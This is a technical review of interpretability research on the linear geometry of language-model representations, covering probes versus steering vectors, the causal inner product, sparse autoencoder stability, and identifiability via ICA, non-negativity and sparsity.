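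An inner product defines lengths and angles. If the ordinary ones are meaningful, only rotations and reflections count as mere changes of coordinates. For these, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so probes and steering vectors change in the same way. Equating the two therefore presupposes an inner product, even if the researcher never mentions one. Training a probe can also presuppose one, because the usual penalty on the squared length of the weights leads to different probes in equivalent models. The difference between two averages transforms correctly without that assumption.

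Removing a direction raises the same problem. In a 2024 study, Arditi and colleagues took the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, then tried both adding it to activations and projecting it out of them. Both interventions worked, which they took as evidence that a single direction controls refusal. As Yao and colleagues point out, the two interventions rest on different assumptions. Addition needs only a displacement, while orthogonal projection also depends on angles, because it uses the displacement as the probe that measures how much to remove.

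In the example, one input has embedding (2, 1) in the first model and (5, 1) in the second. Removing the steering direction from each gives (0, 1) in both models, but the logit of y1 becomes 0 in the first and −0.5 in the second. An ablation that has the same effect in both models must specify a probe w as well as a displacement v, and subtract v(w·f(x))/(w·v) from f(x).

A feature's probe and its displacement can be almost perpendicular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider activations that are sums of many feature vectors, only a few of which are active at once. To read one feature without interference, a probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors, but it doesn't have to be close to the feature's own vector. In one of their constructions, linear probes recover every feature accurately even though the cosine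 between each feature's probe and its own vector can be about 0.1 and the cosines between different features' vectors are about 0.9.

Garg and colleagues also show that this strange geometry disappears if all the probes and feature vectors have lengths close to 1. Each probe then nearly coincides with its feature's vector, and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular. But this restriction on lengths is in the bottom row of the table, so the predictions cannot justify it.

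### Decoding directions and basic features

The claim that the researcher's vector w is the direction that decodes English makes sense in every equivalent model, because A⁻ᵀw gives the same scores there on the same texts. If the embeddings span all d dimensions, it is the only vector that does.

The other claim is that English is one of the network's basic features, a separate axis along which it organises text. The predictions cannot show whether this is true, because a model with representation Af(x) can make the same predictions for any invertible A. Suppose the rows of A are d linearly independent probes, such as one for English and 767 random ones for the smallest GPT-2. Each entry of Af(x) is then one probe's score, so English has its own coordinate. With another choice of A, every coordinate mixes English with something else. Similarly, "English" and "formal" are no more basic than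 their sum and difference unless a further assumption, such as sparsity, singles out particular axes.

If v is the displacement from English to French and w is a probe for formality, then w·v has the same value in every equivalent model. This gives a useful notion of independence, because when w·v is zero, changing the language does not affect the formality score. This notion requires no angles, since it pairs a probe with a displacement. The claim "the probes for English and formality are perpendicular" compares two probes, so it can be true in one model and false in an equivalent one.

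### Why sparse autoencoders depend on coordinates

A sparse autoencoder trained on f and one trained on Af can learn different dictionaries. Suppose the first reconstructs f(x) as Dz, where D contains the dictionary vectors and z contains the feature activations, most of which are zero. An autoencoder for Af could use the dictionary AD and an encoder that undoes A before computing z. It would have the same activations on every text, so a dictionary with the same meaning is available in both models. But training may not find it, because the loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error, which changes from f(x) − Dz to A(f(x) − Dz). Yao and colleagues note that only rotations and reflections preserve this length for all errors.

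Rescaling the embeddings can change which feature a sparse autoencoder learns. Suppose half the embeddings are (3, 0), half are (0, 1), and the dictionary has room for one vector. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, (1, 0) gives an average squared error of 0.5 and (0, 1) gives 4.5, so the autoencoder learns (1, 0). Now suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every embedding by ten and divide the second coordinate of every unembedding by ten. The embeddings become (3, 0) and (0, 10), and the best dictionary vector is (0, 1). If the first coordinate signals English and the second signals sarcasm, a researcher using the original embeddings finds only the English feature, and one using the rescaled embeddings finds only the sarcasm feature.

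Real dictionaries have thousands of vectors, but training them involves the same choice whenever they can't represent everything. Stretching can also affect the sparsity penalty. If every dictionary vector has length 1, a feature in a stretched direction needs larger activations, which increase any penalty that grows with activation size.

At the last layer, one could avoid the dependence on reconstruction error by centring the unembeddings and measuring how much the reconstruction changes the logits. The linear ambiguity does not affect this change. Whichever measure is used, an autoencoder has no single "true" direction for a feature. Garg and colleagues treat its decoder weights as the vectors that represent features and its encoder weights as the probes that read them, and these can legitimately differ.

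### Circles of weekdays

Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such features by grouping the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders into clusters with high cosine similarity and plotting the part of the activations that each cluster reconstructs. Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, they found three in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order around circles. The larger Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

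To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems despite having a weekday circle, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

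An invertible linear map turns a circle into an ellipse, so if weekdays lie on a two-dimensional loop in one model, they also do in any linearly equivalent model, though they may not be equally far from the centre. The search method uses angles to cluster the dictionary and to find principal components, so it could miss the loop in an equivalent model.

Whether a feature counts as reducible also depends partly on the choice of model. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift separate it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Suppose a feature consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second two-dimensional model, it becomes (2a + b, b). The directions that recover a and b are then 135 degrees apart, so no rotation can line them up with perpendicular axes. The feature therefore separates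 into independent parts in one model but not in its twin.

Allowing any invertible linear map, instead of only rotations, repairs the definition. An idealised weekday loop still passes this stricter test. If two coordinates were independent, the seven points would have to form a grid. Because seven is prime, that grid would be a single line, but seven points around an ellipse do not all lie on one line.

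If the vectors for the seven days of the week are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane, so a probe could find a circle or any other shape however the network arranges them. Engels and colleagues limited this risk by fitting their probe to only five principal components. Circles that appear in plots without any fitting to the calendar are better evidence, as are the interventions. This evidence all comes from particular trained networks, mostly in layers before the last, so the theorem about equal predictions does not guarantee that another network has the same loops.

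### The causal inner product

The meanings of concepts might determine angles that the predictions don't. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from pairs of concepts that can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are one such pair, because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't qualify, because a word can't make both changes at once. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes the unembedding directions of any two independently varying concepts perpendicular.

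To find one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, giving every token equal weight. The inner product that they use for two unembedding differences u and v is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

This is the same as whitening the unembeddings (stretching the space until they vary equally in every direction) and then taking ordinary inner products.

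The linear ambiguity does not change the result. It multiplies the unembedding differences by A⁻ᵀ, so

C′ = A⁻ᵀ C A⁻¹, and therefore C′⁻¹ = A C⁻¹ Aᵀ

(A⁻ᵀu)ᵀ (A C⁻¹ Aᵀ) (A⁻ᵀv) = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

Shifting all the unembeddings by the same vector does not affect C either. In the two-dimensional example, the ordinary angle between the directions from y0 to y1 and from y0 to y2 is 90 degrees in one model and 135 degrees in the other. With the causal inner product, the angle is 60 degrees in both.

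The matrix C also gives the missing conversion between probes and steering vectors. An unembedding difference u acts as a probe, and C⁻¹u transforms by A, as a steering vector should. Park and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B. The model's most likely continuation of "Long live the" was "king", and adding a large enough multiple of C⁻¹u, where u was the average male-to-female difference, changed it to "queen". Across their test prompts, this steering raised the odds of "queen" against "king" with little effect on the odds of "King" against "king".

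Park and colleagues found that, under the causal inner product, directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular for most of the 27 concepts they studied. They were surprised that ordinary angles also showed this pattern fairly well in Llama-2. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product showed it.

This inner product is the same in all equivalent models, but so are other sensible choices. Requiring perpendicularity leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. One could also replace C⁻¹ with the covariance matrix of the embeddings f(x). The inner product of u and v would then be the covariance, across texts, of the log ratios f(x)·u and f(x)·v. This depends only on the predictions and the choice of texts, but it generally gives different angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the causal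 inner product but notes that the softmax is the same for any choice of A, so a particular choice needs some other justification.

### Perpendicular by default

Whitening turns any three points in the plane that aren't on a line into an equilateral triangle, so the 60-degree angle in the example doesn't depend on what y0, y1 and y2 mean. In d dimensions, it turns any d + 1 tokens whose differences span the space into the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a regular tetrahedron. Two differences with no token in common are then exactly perpendicular, whatever the tokens mean.

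Real vocabularies have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Golechha and colleagues combine these two points in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They mainly criticize *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to hierarchies. The extended theory predicts, for example, that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". Golechha and colleagues found similar patterns for categories filled with random objects, and even for untrained unembeddings.

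Part of the explanation is that mammals are a subset of animals. Suppose whitening makes the vectors a, b and c of three tokens perpendicular, each with length 1. Let the parent category be their average, p = (a + b + c)/3, and let the child category contain only the first token. Then p·(a − p) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the parent is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. (The critics' own example uses sums instead of averages, for which this inner product is −2.)

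Kiho Park, the lead author of both papers, conceded in a reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. Park also objected that the critics had claimed joy and sadness were perpendicular without estimating a vector for joy. He used the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy.

Park's new baselines vary in strength. In one, he replaced each parent with a random one, and the perpendicularity disappeared. Lee and colleagues explain why this is weak evidence. If the child m and a random parent r are nearly perpendicular, then r·(m − r) is about −|r|², so r and m − r cannot be perpendicular. A better baseline shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, so that a category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running". Perpendicularity persisted as long as the child's tokens were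 also among the parent's. When Park estimated the two vectors from separate sets of tokens, perpendicularity disappeared for the shuffled unembeddings but remained for the real ones. Some of the hierarchical pattern therefore depends on meaning.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for hierarchical geometry. They found that words close together in WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of others, occur near each other in text more often. If co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in a symmetrical tree, the leading principal components of word2vec embeddings must separate broad branches first, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They observed this pattern in word2vec and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. On this account, the geometry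 is real but reflects which words appear together, and it need not come from a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

The objection about whitening also applies to the earlier results on separate concepts. Near-perpendicularity is expected by default, so the large inner products are more informative. In Llama-2, English-to-French had a high causal inner product with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish but a near-zero one with German-to-Spanish. Even this pattern may partly reflect shared tokens, since two edges of a regular simplex, such as a tetrahedron, are perpendicular exactly when they share no corner.

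### What the geometry of one network is evidence of

One might object that a trained network has only one set of weights, so its equivalent models are hypothetical and the angles in it are as real as its predictions.

Two networks with identical predictions can learn differently from the next example if the angles between their embeddings differ. Suppose we fine-tune only the unembeddings, using one gradient step on a text x1. This adds a multiple of f(x1) to each unembedding, so the logits of another text x2 change in proportion to f(x1)·f(x2). If the embeddings of x1 and x2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their inner product is 0 and the step has no effect on the logits of x2. In an equivalent model with embeddings (2, 0) and (1, 1), the inner product is 2, so the same step does change them. Angles and lengths also affect what regularised probes, autoencoders and nearest-neighbour searches find.

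The geometry is therefore evidence about this network and what shaped it, including the initial weights, optimiser, architecture and data. Park and colleagues suggest that initialisation or some implicit effect of training may explain why ordinary angles worked in Llama-2. In Gemma, they suspect that sharing one matrix between input and output tokens makes the origin of the unembeddings meaningful. Jiang and colleagues likewise needed an argument about gradient descent to explain why embedding and unembedding differences align.

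Yao and colleagues argue that an angle must be stable across random seeds and training runs before a researcher can attribute it to more than a single run. Evidence that linear maps between language models are often close to rotations makes such stability plausible, but doesn't establish it for any particular angle. An angle that does recur is probably a consequence of the training recipe, and changing the optimiser or the architecture would show which part is responsible.

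### Residual stream, queries and keys

How much freedom remains also depends on where in a transformer one measures. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. One can rotate the whole stream or multiply it by a constant, adjust the weights that read and write it, and leave the network's output essentially the same, but the normalisation before each layer generally rules out unequal stretching. These changes to the weights therefore preserve angles in the residual stream but not lengths. (A different network with the same predictions could still have entirely different angles there.)

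The embedding f(x) just after the final normalisation can change in more ways without affecting the model's predictions. Many models multiply each of its coordinates by a learned gain. If the unembedding matrix is separate from the input embedding matrix, we can multiply a gain by 10 and divide the matching column of the unembedding matrix by 10. The result is still an ordinary transformer with the same predictions, but the angles between its last-layer embeddings are different.

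Attention has a similar linear ambiguity. Each attention head computes a query vector q at one position and a key vector k at another, and the score q·k helps determine how much information moves between them. Replacing every query by Λq and every key by Λ⁻ᵀk, for any invertible matrix Λ, leaves these scores unchanged. This replacement can change the cosines between keys without affecting the residual stream, so cosines between keys can be arbitrary even when those in the residual stream are meaningful.

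Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Yao and colleagues show that this reduces, but does not eliminate, the freedom to change keys and queries without changing the attention scores. Typically, one can still rotate and rescale each pair of key coordinates separately, as long as one makes a compensating change to the queries. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. Tripling the first pair of coordinates in every key and dividing that pair by three in every query preserves all the attention scores, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8.

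This can change what a system does. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long texts, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works, but two settings of the weights that compute the same function can lead it to discard different tokens. They propose measuring the difference between two keys by the average squared change in attention score when one replaces the other:

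d(k1, k2)² = average over queries of (q·(k1 − k2))²

This distance has the same value in both settings, because it depends on the keys only through the scores that the network uses.

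## Removing the linear ambiguity with further assumptions

A network's predictions don't determine which directions are its basic features, so any method for finding them needs further assumptions. Researchers have assumed that the features vary independently, that activations are non-negative and no larger than necessary, or that only a few features are active at once. Mixing the features with a general matrix usually destroys these properties, so assuming them can help pick out one set of axes from all the linearly equivalent ones.

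### Independent features

Independent component analysis usually begins by whitening the embeddings. Let C be the covariance matrix of f(x). After subtracting the mean, multiplying by C^(−1/2) gives coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A second model with f′(x) = A f(x) has covariance C′ = ACAᵀ, and its whitened embeddings equal the first model's multiplied by

R = C′^(−1/2) A C^(1/2)

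Multiplying out RRᵀ gives the identity, so R is a rotation or reflection. Whitening has removed all the stretching.

The shape of the cloud of embeddings can then determine the rotation. Suppose two independent features are each spread evenly over an interval, so the whitened embeddings fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. Only the rotations and reflections that map the square onto itself keep the coordinates independent, and these change only the coordinates' order and signs. This method fails for a Gaussian cloud, because whitening makes it look the same after any rotation. ICA therefore looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian, as measured by a contrast function.

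Nelson and colleagues proved that small errors stay small under this procedure. If the embeddings from two training runs match up to a linear map with error at most ε, then after whitening and ICA they match up to the order and signs of the coordinates, with error at most Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the contrast function and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. They can be large if the embeddings hardly vary in some directions, because whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation.

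The whitened clouds from the two runs have the same shape, so a search for the least Gaussian axes finds matching axes in both, provided that one set is clearly best and the search reaches it. These axes need not correspond to independent features or to anything in the world.

ICA cannot return correlated concepts exactly, because whitening forces its coordinates to be uncorrelated. Suppose being in English and being formal have a correlation of 0.6 in some corpus. If ICA treats the two concepts alike, each recovered coordinate has a correlation of about 0.95 with its concept. ICA might instead recover English exactly and return only the part of formality that English does not predict, which has a correlation of 0.8 with formality. If the two concepts had a correlation of 0.9, treating them alike would give 0.85. Two runs could agree perfectly on their coordinates even though those coordinates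 don't match the concepts exactly.

Nelson and colleagues tried ICA on the pairs of networks they had aligned with rigid and linear maps, and measured its improvement over simple reordering as a share of the best rigid map's improvement. The share was 59% and 38% for the two pairs of masked autoencoders, 40% for ResNet-18 and 25% for Pythia-160M. The rigid map has an advantage because it is fitted to matched vectors from both networks, which ICA does not use, but ICA still left most of the error that a rotation could have corrected in the language model.

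### From matching axes to latent variables

To conclude that the axes are the latent variables, one has to assume that those variables are independent and non-Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues also assume that an autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly, and that neither its decoder nor the true generator distorts small distances much. Their example of such a generator draws a white square and moves it sideways. A small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. (The edges must be slightly blurred. With sharp edges, the distance between two images grows as the square root of the step, so the generator stretches very small steps without limit.)

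They tested this result on four image datasets with known factors, such as an object's shape and colour. They trained ordinary autoencoders, varying only the weight decay, and applied ICA to the compressed vectors. The table compares the results with those of three methods that add penalties to separate the factors. Modularity measures whether each coordinate encodes only one factor, explicitness measures how fully the coordinates capture the factors, and compactness measures whether each factor appears in only one coordinate.

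| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

ICA did well for such a simple method, but the conditions were favourable. Nelson and colleagues chose datasets to match the theorem's assumptions and used the true factors to select the best settings. On MPI3D, the only dataset of real photographs, β-TCVAE had a modularity of 0.51 and ICA had 0.44.

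Their last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Such images differ between laboratories and experiments for technical reasons unrelated to biology. They trained classifiers to distinguish cells with a disrupted gene from untreated cells, then tested them on plates of cells not used in training. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.663 with the original embeddings, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679. ICA scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the random rotation for all six genes.

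The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when a few coordinates hold the relevant information. An unregularised linear probe would gain nothing from ICA, because whitening and rotation are invertible linear maps. The experiment is good evidence that ICA found axes more useful than random ones, but it cannot show that ICA recovered the true latent variables behind these images, because nobody knows what they are.

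### Non-negative activations

Zhou and Klindt recover individual features without ICA, for classifiers whose embeddings have no negative entries. In their model, each class produces a vector z of n non-negative latent variables, which are independent given the class and exponentially distributed with rates that depend on it. The classes are equally common, and the product of the rates is the same for every class. If the embedding has exactly n dimensions and the classes are varied enough, the lowest-loss embedding is Az for some invertible matrix A.

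Since z can be any non-negative vector, the embedding is always non-negative only if A has no negative entries. Many matrices meet this condition, so Zhou and Klindt also assume that the network minimizes its average squared activation, given a fixed total variance within classes. They prove that A then has exactly one positive entry in each row and each column, so each neuron encodes one latent variable, up to scale.

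For example, take two latent variables, z1 and z2, that each have mean 1 and variance 1 within a class. A neuron that encodes z1 alone has an average squared activation of 2, the variance plus the squared mean. A neuron that encodes (z1 + z2)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its average squared activation is 3. Mixing the variables therefore increases the energy. If negative activations were possible, the neuron could encode (z1 − z2)/√2, which has mean 0 and an average squared activation of 1, so mixing would lower the energy instead.

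The theorem requires exactly as many neurons as latent variables, since more would leave part of the embedding undetermined and fewer would generally make it nonlinear. It also does not apply to most language models because their embeddings have negative entries.

Zhou and Klindt simulated five latent variables and 100 classes, and measured the average correlation between each variable and its matching neuron. Only three of ten networks reached 0.9 within a million training steps without weight decay, but all ten did with a weight decay of 0.03. The table shows the results of keeping this weight decay and relaxing other assumptions.

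| Change | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Latent variables dependent within each class | 0.968 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.968 |
| Product of the rates differs widely between classes | 0.662 |
| The same, with a bias in the final layer | 0.962 |
| Each latent value's sign flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Each latent value's sign flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |

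The theorem doesn't explain the third row, because a network that can use negative activations should be able to save energy by mixing features. Weight decay penalises weights rather than activations, so it may keep the features apart for a different reason.

### A few active features at a time

Sparsity is a more natural assumption for language models because it allows many more features than dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional dictionary could contain the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one feature can be active at a time, the embedding (2, 2) must come from the third feature at strength 2, since it is not a multiple of either other vector. If two features can be active, (2, 2) could also come from the first and second features, each at strength 2. Choosing the combination with the fewest active features would resolve this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity of (3, 2), which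 could be the first feature at strength 3 and the second at 2, or the first at 1 and the third at 2.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent. Here it is 3, because any two of the vectors are independent but the third is the sum of the others. A code with at most k active features is unique if the spark is greater than 2k. If two such codes gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k dictionary vectors that adds up to zero, which the spark condition rules out. In d dimensions, any d + 1 vectors are dependent, so the condition allows at most d/2 active features, which is 384 for the smallest GPT-2.

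An invertible matrix keeps independent vectors independent, so the linear ambiguity does not change the spark. Zhou and Klindt use this in their theorem about sparse latent variables. They assume that at most k of the latent variables z are active, that the labels depend on z only through the weighted sums Dz, and that the spark of D is greater than 2k. If the embedding has enough dimensions, the part of it that affects the predictions is BDz, where B is a matrix that loses no information. BD has the same spark as D, so z is the only vector with at most k active variables that fits the embedding.

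A unique code may still be impossible to read with a linear probe. In the example, a probe w for the third feature would have to score 0 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which forces w to be zero, but it would also have to score 1 on (1, 1). Garg and colleagues show that with m features, of which k are active, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear decoder, while linear probes for all the features need roughly k² log(m/k), up to a factor of log k. A failed linear probe for English is therefore weak evidence that the embedding lacks an English feature.

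Zhou and Klindt's theorem also assumes that the dictionary is known. In their simulation, the labels depended on 16 latent variables through eight weighted sums. Given the learned matrix, a sparse decoder recovered the variables almost perfectly when one, two or three were active, while a linear decoder explained only about half of their variance. When an algorithm had to learn the dictionary from the embeddings alone, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable and notably lower with more. Zhou and Klindt offer the theorem as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders, but a sparse autoencoder has to solve the harder problem of learning the dictionary as well.

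Their tests on real networks examined single neurons rather than sparse codes. They scored each neuron's interpretability and found its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. The two scores were positively correlated in all 12 comparisons among four vision models. The relation was weaker for GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which they tested on 100,000 common words, one word at a time. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations between the two scores were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. Interpretable neurons seem more likely to have counterparts in other networks, but a neuron that responds to one common category would be easy to interpret and to match whether or not the spark condition holds.

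### Atomic features

When the dictionary is unknown, a different dictionary might describe the same embeddings equally well. Earlier work showed that if the features occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary with the same number of features and the same limit on active ones can do so. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extended this result to dictionaries of other sizes.

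They assume that every embedding is a sum of at most K of M dictionary vectors of length 1, with non-negative strengths. They also need a stricter version of the spark condition: no combination of up to 2K vectors may come close to cancelling out, relative to the size of its coefficients. Finally, every set of K features must occur together, with strengths varied enough that they do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional spaces. Under these assumptions, they prove that no dictionary meeting the same cancellation condition can describe the embeddings with fewer than K active features. Any dictionary with fewer than M vectors needs at least 2K active features for some inputs.

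They give an informal example of someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. The word saves space until the person sees a tree alone. Describing it then takes two words, the new one and another that removes the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient if trees appear both with and without sidewalks.

Ordinary language does not contain every combination of features. For instance, no text is about dogs without being about animals. Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for such hierarchies, but it recovers only when each feature is active, not its direction. If z_dog is positive only when z_animal is, then for any λ ≥ 0

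z_animal a + z_dog b = (z_animal + λ z_dog) a + z_dog (b − λa)

where a and b are the vectors for "animal" and "dog". Both sides use the same number of features and activate them on the same texts, but the vector for "dog" is b on the left and b − λa on the right. Sparsity alone therefore cannot support a claim about the angle between the vectors for "animal" and "dog", even if it determines which texts activate each.

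To test their theory, Peng and colleagues derive predictions about autoencoders that are too small to hold every feature. They prove that a nearly optimal dictionary of size m recovers every feature whose frequency is at least C times the total frequency of all features outside the m most common. They therefore expect small dictionaries to share many features with larger ones, dictionaries trained on different data to share the features that are frequent in both datasets, and large enough dictionaries to contain both broad and narrow features.

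The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on text embeddings from a Gemini model and a Llama-based model called Nemotron. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal components shared at most 15%. A feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries, which had narrower features for "ab" and "ap", but recovered in the largest ones. The drop disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more active features.

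The tests were worth doing because many researchers expected features to keep splitting as dictionaries grew. But the theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it doesn't predict how many features should match. A 30% match would have fitted it as well as 70%. Comparing the two models gives more direct evidence about whether networks share features. About 11,000 features, or roughly 8% of each model's largest dictionary, matched between Gemini and Nemotron with an activation correlation of at least 0.7.

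### What trained autoencoders find

Even if the ideal sparse code is unique, training may not find it. The simplest check is to train several autoencoders on the same activations, starting from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this with 131,000-feature autoencoders on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared between runs. The paper suggests treating the features as a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

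Later estimates of the share of features that match range from almost none to most, partly because researchers count matches differently. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports 1.1% to 3.9%, counting two features as a match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three scores, the strictest of which requires a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to give the same match. The type of autoencoder and the amount of training also affect the estimates, so these percentages are hard to compare.

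*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table includes other types of autoencoder they trained on the same layer. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active, while the first type penalizes activation size.

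| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a size penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Allowing more active features made TopK autoencoders less stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same trend, with about 64% of features stable with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. One would expect this from the spark condition, which is harder to meet when more features are active. In the GPT-2 study, more training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

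The unstable features matter less than one would expect from their number. Removing them hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower frequency. Many unstable features respond to word fragments or punctuation. A common property such as the language of a text is probably a safer candidate for a stable feature, and this is easy to check by training a few more autoencoders.

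Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features often come from different choices of axes within the same subspace. They simulated 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary has a spark of at most 3, far too low for the eight features active at once. In GPT-2, the subspace of the unstable features was also similar across runs, but its effective dimension was about 450 to 500 out of 768, so some of that similarity would occur by chance.

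Stability helps rule out some features that only seem meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations of the features could still score well, but very few features were stable.

Training can fail even when the code is unique. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) reports an experiment on sparse sums of random vectors in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. Random vectors have a spark of 769 with probability one, so the uniqueness condition holds easily. With 3,072 vectors, a TopK autoencoder learned a dictionary with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true one. With about 9,000 vectors, the cosine fell to 0.23, and the learned activations were almost uncorrelated with the true ones.

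A different training method recovered nearly everything in all 16 of their simulated settings. It finds the feature activations by solving a separate optimisation problem for each input, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder computes them in one pass through a linear encoder. Separate runs of this method still disagreed on real activations from two vision models and two small language models. The dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.84 between runs and the feature activations a correlation of 0.78, which are 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best existing method's scores.

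In the simulations, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true dictionary, but Choi and colleagues point out that it does not prove recovery. In their results for one vision model, a simpler version of the method had higher agreement between runs than the full version, even though 5,564 of the simpler version's 12,288 features were near-duplicates.

All these experiments vary the autoencoder but keep the network fixed. A feature that appears in every autoencoder could still be absent from a second network, so researchers also have to compare networks.

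### What more data can fix

A researcher can sometimes separate the features by collecting suitable data instead of assuming independence or sparsity outright. Suppose the embeddings are As, where s contains uncorrelated latent variables whose variances differ between two kinds of text, such as news and forum posts. If C1 and C2 are the covariance matrices of the embeddings for the two kinds of text, the eigenvectors of C2C1⁻¹ (the vectors that this matrix only rescales) are the columns of A, up to scale. The method works even if the latent variables are Gaussian.

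Let A have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), as in the earlier example. Suppose both latent variables have variance 1 in news, and in forum posts the first has variance 4 while the second still has variance 1. Then C1 has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), C2 has rows (17, 1) and (1, 1), and C2C1⁻¹ has rows (4, −3) and (0, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which match the columns of A, (2, 0) and (1, 1), up to scale. If both variances had quadrupled, C2C1⁻¹ would be four times the identity and every nonzero vector would be an eigenvector. For the same reason, time-contrastive learning needs the variances to change in different ways.

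A third kind of text makes it possible to check the assumptions. If they hold, comparing it with either of the other two should give the same eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors differ, the latent variables are probably correlated in at least one kind of text.

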